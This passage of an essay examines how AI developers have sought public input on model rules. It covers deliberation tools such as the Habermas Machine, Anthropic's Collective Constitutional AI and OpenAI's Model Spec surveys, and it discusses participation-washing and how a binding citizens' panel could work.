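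Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

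This method is better suited to choosing a model's values than Polis is, because it asks directly how a model should behave and why. The approval figures are encouraging, but they come from people who had just spent time with a sympathetic interviewer and had nothing at stake. The chatbot also has a lot of influence, because it puts each person's values into words, and the other participants judge those words without ever meeting the person.

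### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts a common statement for a group that disagrees. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. A typical session works like this:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
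2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how he or she would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. Participants rank these and then choose between the best original and the best revision.

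In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus each time the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with brief training, so the result does not show that the machine beats professionals. The experiment also left out the critique round, which might have helped either side. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

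People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain roughly equals one person changing sides in every fifth group. Agreement did not change when other groups only read and rated one another's opinions. The drafting seems to have caused the increase, though perhaps the AI did not, since opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

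Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine sided with the majority, as a system that seeks approval might. They converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated how far each group statement leaned towards either side. Minority views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, 29 per cent. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Participants, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

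Tessler and colleagues also ran an online assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population. It considered nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, and the machine does not check facts, so a false crime statistic that everyone in a group believes can end up in their common statement. All the experiments concerned British public policy, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people would settle a rule for a chatbot.

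### Does private exchange with a machine count as deliberation?

In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, criticizes the Habermas Machine experiments because participants never spoke to one another. He thinks much of deliberation's democratic value comes from the friction of meeting opponents, which teaches people what the other side cares about. He also points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. In his view, they may have built a machine that only produces consensus.

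The machine meets some of Habermas's conditions. Nobody can interrupt or intimidate anyone, each predicted ranking has equal weight, and any participant can object to the draft. It may address Sanders's worry about confident speakers better than a meeting would, since nobody hears an accent or sees who is speaking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people may be more candid in private.

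However, participants read one another's responses only after a model has merged them into one text, whereas Habermas required that people hear each other directly. If a participant objects that the asylum speech would endanger her family, the others may read a sentence about "potential harms to vulnerable groups". They cannot ask her what she means, and she cannot tell whether they understood. Habermas also expected people to be moved by one another's reasons, but the groups that read those reasons in full did not converge. The process looks more like mediation, in which a go-between finds wording that everyone can accept. Mediation can produce actual endorsement, which Gabriel values, but it gives a weaker claim to legitimacy than agreement among people who have answered each other's objections.

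### Larger groups and smaller minorities

The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of at most five, which a human mediator can manage. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest reaching 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and the researchers warn that seeking endorsement from large groups may produce bland statements. Minority views could also disappear in the first round. If one person in ten holds a view and these people are spread evenly, each table will have only one person who holds it.

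Summaries by ordinary language models have a similar weakness. They often underrepresent minority viewpoints, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who cite 2025 research by Zhu and colleagues. The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, possibly because dissenters could criticise the draft. Dissenters can't do that when a company simply asks a chatbot to summarise 10,000 public comments.

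Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to extract claims from people's comments and sort them by topic. Readers can trace each claim to the original quotations to check whether the summary is fair.

Generative social choice offers a mathematical guarantee of representation. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write new statements and predict how much each person would support them, then select a short list. If five statements are to represent 1,000 people, the method assigns 200 people to each. Whenever 200 people would all support some possible statement to a given degree, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she supports at least that much. This guarantee is modest because it covers only one of the 200, and it depends on the model's predictions being accurate. Still, it prevents a large minority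 from being left out entirely. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules of this type on Americans' opinions about protest. When only a few opinions were selected on controversial questions, these rules generally left fewer people without an opinion they approved of than a rule that looked for agreement across political groups. But even with a list that fairly represents the people who want the asylum speech written, annotated or refused, the developer still has to decide which of the three to do.

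### Helping people deliberate, or doing it for them

Software can also prepare people to talk to one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,173 Americans, in groups of three, discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

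The groups that had used the chatbot scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on discussion quality than the groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31), and about 62 per cent of them scored above the typical video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The gains appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, which is where help is most needed. People changed their opinions by about the same amount in all three conditions, so the chatbot does not seem to have pushed them further than discussion alone would have. The same language model served as both the chatbot and the judge of quality, so its scores may favour the style of argument it encourages, although Li and colleagues also compared a sample of them with human judgments and another model's scores.

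In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviewed each of 746 Americans and then represented that person in a discussion with other agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. Participants rated their satisfaction with this process 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI that decided alone and 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves. Even when they joined, everyone else in the discussion was an AI agent speaking for a simulated person, so the study did not compare agents with a real discussion among citizens.

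Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 deliberations in which every participant was simulated. An agent pulled the budget closer to its client's wishes if the client had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on one company's model. The people with an advantage would be those who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one, rather than Sanders's confident speakers. Limits on message length could reduce this advantage. A more basic problem is that the objections that might change a person's mind go to the agent instead, and if the agent makes a concession on the asylum speech, its client has not agreed to anything.

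### Accepting a decision one opposed

Most of these experiments measured agreement or satisfaction, not whether the people who lost accepted the result. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether software could increase it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on proposals such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

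Before seeing the result, about half of the participants explored a chart of the others, where they could read and hear people describe experiences related to the proposal. This group trusted the decisions about 0.7 standard deviations more and reported understanding them better. Their views on the policies did not measurably change. Some participants had also given an AI interviewer a long account of their own lives and beliefs. They felt more heard, but the chart increased their trust by less, perhaps because they had put more into the process and resented losing.

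The finding suggests how to fix a weakness of Meta's forum, which published ratings but few of the participants' reasons. If a company adds counterarguments to the asylum speech, a user who objects may accept the rule more readily after hearing from the people who wanted it. But the decisions in the experiment were fake, and Fulay and colleagues selected the people on the chart so that the majority always appeared to oppose the participant. They needed to do this to study losing, but it means the chart raised people's trust in a vote rigged against them. A company could use the same display to win acceptance for a rule it had already chosen.

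## How AI companies have used public input

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried using public input to shape the documents that govern their models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public had written and voted on. OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries and then revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Both companies decided for themselves which results to use.

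### A constitution from the public

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model writes pairs of answers to a request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. Training then makes such answers more likely. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, saw that members of the public could write the list. Its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes written principles as a way to steer a model directly.

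*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations tried this in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a version of Polis and generally had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

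The voters fell into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by Polis's group-aware consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, to make the two easier to compare. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, a score that a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it. Of the two invented statements about the asylum speech, the one in favour of offering counterarguments on request (0.765) would have made the list, but the one in favour of simply writing the speech (0.665) would not. The second statement might have been included if Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas.

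The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote each merged statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained one model on this public constitution and another on its standard one, and kept everything else the same.

Huang and colleagues are open about other choices that mattered. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. They also wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They doubt that the opening statements affected the outcome much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

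### How the two models differed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

The models themselves performed almost identically on tests of ability:

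| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings come from people comparing two models' answers side by side. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues label the last row of their table "harmfulness" but discuss it as harmlessness, where higher scores are better. On that reading, the standard model did slightly better, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

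The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race and disability. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The lower bias is the most encouraging result, but Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

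On a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' survey answers, the public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions on political questions. That would be a sensible result of asking people for rules, since someone can have firm views on asylum and still not want a chatbot to give opinions on it. Resemblance to public opinion is therefore a poor test of whether a model follows the public's rules. Huang and colleagues did not measure rule-following directly and had only examples in which the models' answers differed in the expected direction.

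Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. But they built the constitution from the statements with the most agreement, which favours principles that few people would dispute. They also did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the model had to weigh helpfulness against impartiality itself in cases like the asylum speech. They suggest that adding deliberation could produce a more considered public view.

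### What reached Claude

Anthropic used little of the public constitution in the models it released. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, which encourages respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the values the company wants Claude to have and why. It lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen external reviewers were Catholic clergy. Anthropic says in its announcement that it sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models, and that it will probably consult more experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, but it doesn't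 mention a public process.

One practical reason may be that people can vote on short statements much more easily than on a document of over 35,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words). But a citizens' assembly could read a draft and propose amendments, as the expert reviewers presumably did.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many hoped for more time away from work. The survey was about 80 times as large as the 2023 experiment. However, it included only users, and a developer can't learn which rules users would accept by asking what they hope to gain from AI.

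### OpenAI's early experiments

CIP calls its public input processes "alignment assemblies" and ran one with OpenAI in June 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes an online survey, similar to Polis, that produced a ranked list of the AI risks that most concerned the US public. CIP and OpenAI intended the list to inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. That aim is too general for an outsider to tell whether the list changed any release.

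CIP later started Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI, each with roughly a thousand people across dozens of countries. The consultations include a broader range of people than the earlier projects, which recruited Americans, but developers have no duty to act on the answers.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how to decide democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the winners included the creators of the moral graph and of generative social choice.

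OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the funded teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This weakens the case for basing a rule on a single survey, because majority support may not last. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

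The Collective Dialogues team had more success in finding agreement. All the guidelines it developed with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, but a majority vote overruled them. Participants also supported updating the rules regularly as problems and AI capabilities changed, with 85 per cent in favour on average.

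OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of that February's changes to the Model Spec.

### The 2025 survey on the Model Spec

A larger exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty requests to a chatbot. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking. OpenAI had selected the requests and generated the answers, three of which were meant to reflect different realistic opinions about the best response.

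To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, a random ranking would have scored 50 per cent. The model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from a match between the Spec's text and participants' views.

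The average also hides the most important disagreements. People largely agreed with the Spec on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but disagreed with it more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The asylum speech is political content, where a developer most needs to give the losing side a reason to accept its rule.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed nuances that the automated method missed, such as the value people placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals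 against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints.

One adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results. The Spec had already allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new wording allows such content for a broad audience whatever the political topic, politician or party. The model may therefore write the asylum speech for a general audience, but the rule does not settle whether it should add counterarguments.

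OpenAI declined to adopt two proposals that had considerable support:

- Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI thought this carried a substantial risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale.
- Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly.

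OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. For example, someone who prefers a one-sided speech to one with a note giving counterarguments may dislike only that note, or may object to all unrequested counterarguments. A researcher or model has to guess which, and that guess can become a rule for everyone.

### What happened to the erotica proposal

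In October 2025, less than two months after the survey results came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He described this as treating "adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a new focus on business customers and revenue. It also reports technical problems in testing, including difficulty removing references to bestiality and incest.

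The technical problems support OpenAI's earlier claim that the feature needed more work. But OpenAI moved towards the participants' preference and then away from it without asking them or a similar group either time. When a survey creates no obligations, the public has no way to object through it if the company's priorities change.

OpenAI does not appear to have held another such survey in 2026. In March, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) listed collective alignment as one way the company gathers public feedback but reported no new round. It said that any employee can propose changes to the Spec and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version.

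In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by the company's description, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Under the Spec, the model should also consider the circumstances of people its work affects, such as an asylum seeker, but they have no part in deciding how it does so.

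### Who controlled the agenda

Agenda control is power over which questions, options and background materials participants see. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more of this power than OpenAI's survey did, because it let them write their own principles. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria for judging an answer, but only for requests that OpenAI had selected. If none of those requests involved a campaign speech, participants could not have added one that did.

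Anthropic's researchers still decided which of the participants' statements were relevant. For example, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. Now that AI agents can send emails and fill in forms, whether they should report crimes is a practical question, but the moderators removed the public's answer before anyone could use it.

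Neither company asked participants about its broader conduct, such as when to release a model or how to make money from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover organisational and governance decisions, and they worry that it could distract from the need for public input on those decisions. For example, a company could let the public choose the tone of a chatbot's political answers but decide on its own whether to sell campaigns a tool for targeting voters.

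### Is this participation-washing?

Participation-washing means presenting a consultation as shared power when participants cannot affect the decision. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned about it in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguished participation as work, such as labelling data; participation as consultation, in which organisers ask for people's views at particular moments; and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and shared power. Both companies' projects were consultations in this sense.

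Whether these exercises were also participation-washing depends on what the companies claimed. Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers trained a chatbot on the results, but participants could easily have assumed that the invitation meant the commercial product. Huang and colleagues were more careful in their paper, where they avoided claiming to represent the will of the American public and recognised the responsibility involved in invoking democratic legitimacy.

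OpenAI published its data, explained why it had turned down popular proposals and named legitimacy among its concerns. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to do this. But it later wrote that mechanisms like collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how AI behaves. That claim is too strong for a survey of about 1,000 people who had some influence over the Spec but whose answers OpenAI was free to reject.

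### The companies' reasons for keeping control

Both companies presented their projects as early experiments. Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier language model trained on principles from the public, and it would have been reckless to promise in advance to deploy the result. That was a good reason for caution in 2023, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic's 2026 constitution, written after the experiment had produced a usable model, involved experts but apparently no public process.

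A stronger reason for developers to keep a veto is that they are responsible for preventing serious harm. No vote should oblige a company to release a model that helps people build biological weapons. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, where the strictest safety rules are. The responsibility to prevent serious harm supports putting some questions beyond a vote, but not keeping a veto over everything else, including whether a legal campaign speech should come with counterarguments.

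OpenAI also argues that participants could not see some of the relevant risks because they judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees a single tailored political message may find it harmless, while the company has to consider what happens if a campaign sends millions of them. Similarly, participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots. These are weaknesses in the survey, but a deliberative poll could have covered such risks in its briefing. OpenAI says that future methods should provide more context and more time for deliberation. Some evidence, such as how people evade safeguards, may have to stay confidential, but a small panel could still examine it under a duty of secrecy, as jurors sometimes do.

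### What a binding arrangement would require

If a developer wanted to let a citizens' panel decide how its model handles the asylum speech, it would have to publish the question, the level of support needed for a decision and a short list of grounds for rejecting the result, such as illegality or a serious safety risk, before recruiting anyone. Otherwise it could see the result first and then choose a reason to reject it.

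An independent organiser would select the panel and prepare the briefing. Panel members could add options that the company had left out, and would vote on the exact wording that goes into the constitution or Spec. If the company refused the result, it would have to explain why publicly to an independent body that could overrule it. Since opinions and models change, the rule would need an expiry date or a regular review.

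If a company adopted a rule chosen by a panel, somebody would also have to check that the model follows it. Huang and colleagues could not measure this directly, but it has become easier to test. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios covering as much of its Model Spec as possible, and outside testers could write similar scenarios for the panel's rule. OpenAI notes that training can lag behind the Spec and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, so adopting a rule would not guarantee that the model behaves accordingly.

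The company would also have to give up the option of walking away, which Cohen identified as an obstacle to joint reasoning. A company can easily withdraw a public pledge when keeping it would hurt the business. A contract with the organiser or a clause in the company's charter would be harder to escape if someone outside the company could enforce it. Legislation would be stronger still, and it could also bind competitors, so the company would not lose customers to them by accepting the panel's decision. But a national law would let only one country's public bind the company, while the model's rules affect people in many countries.
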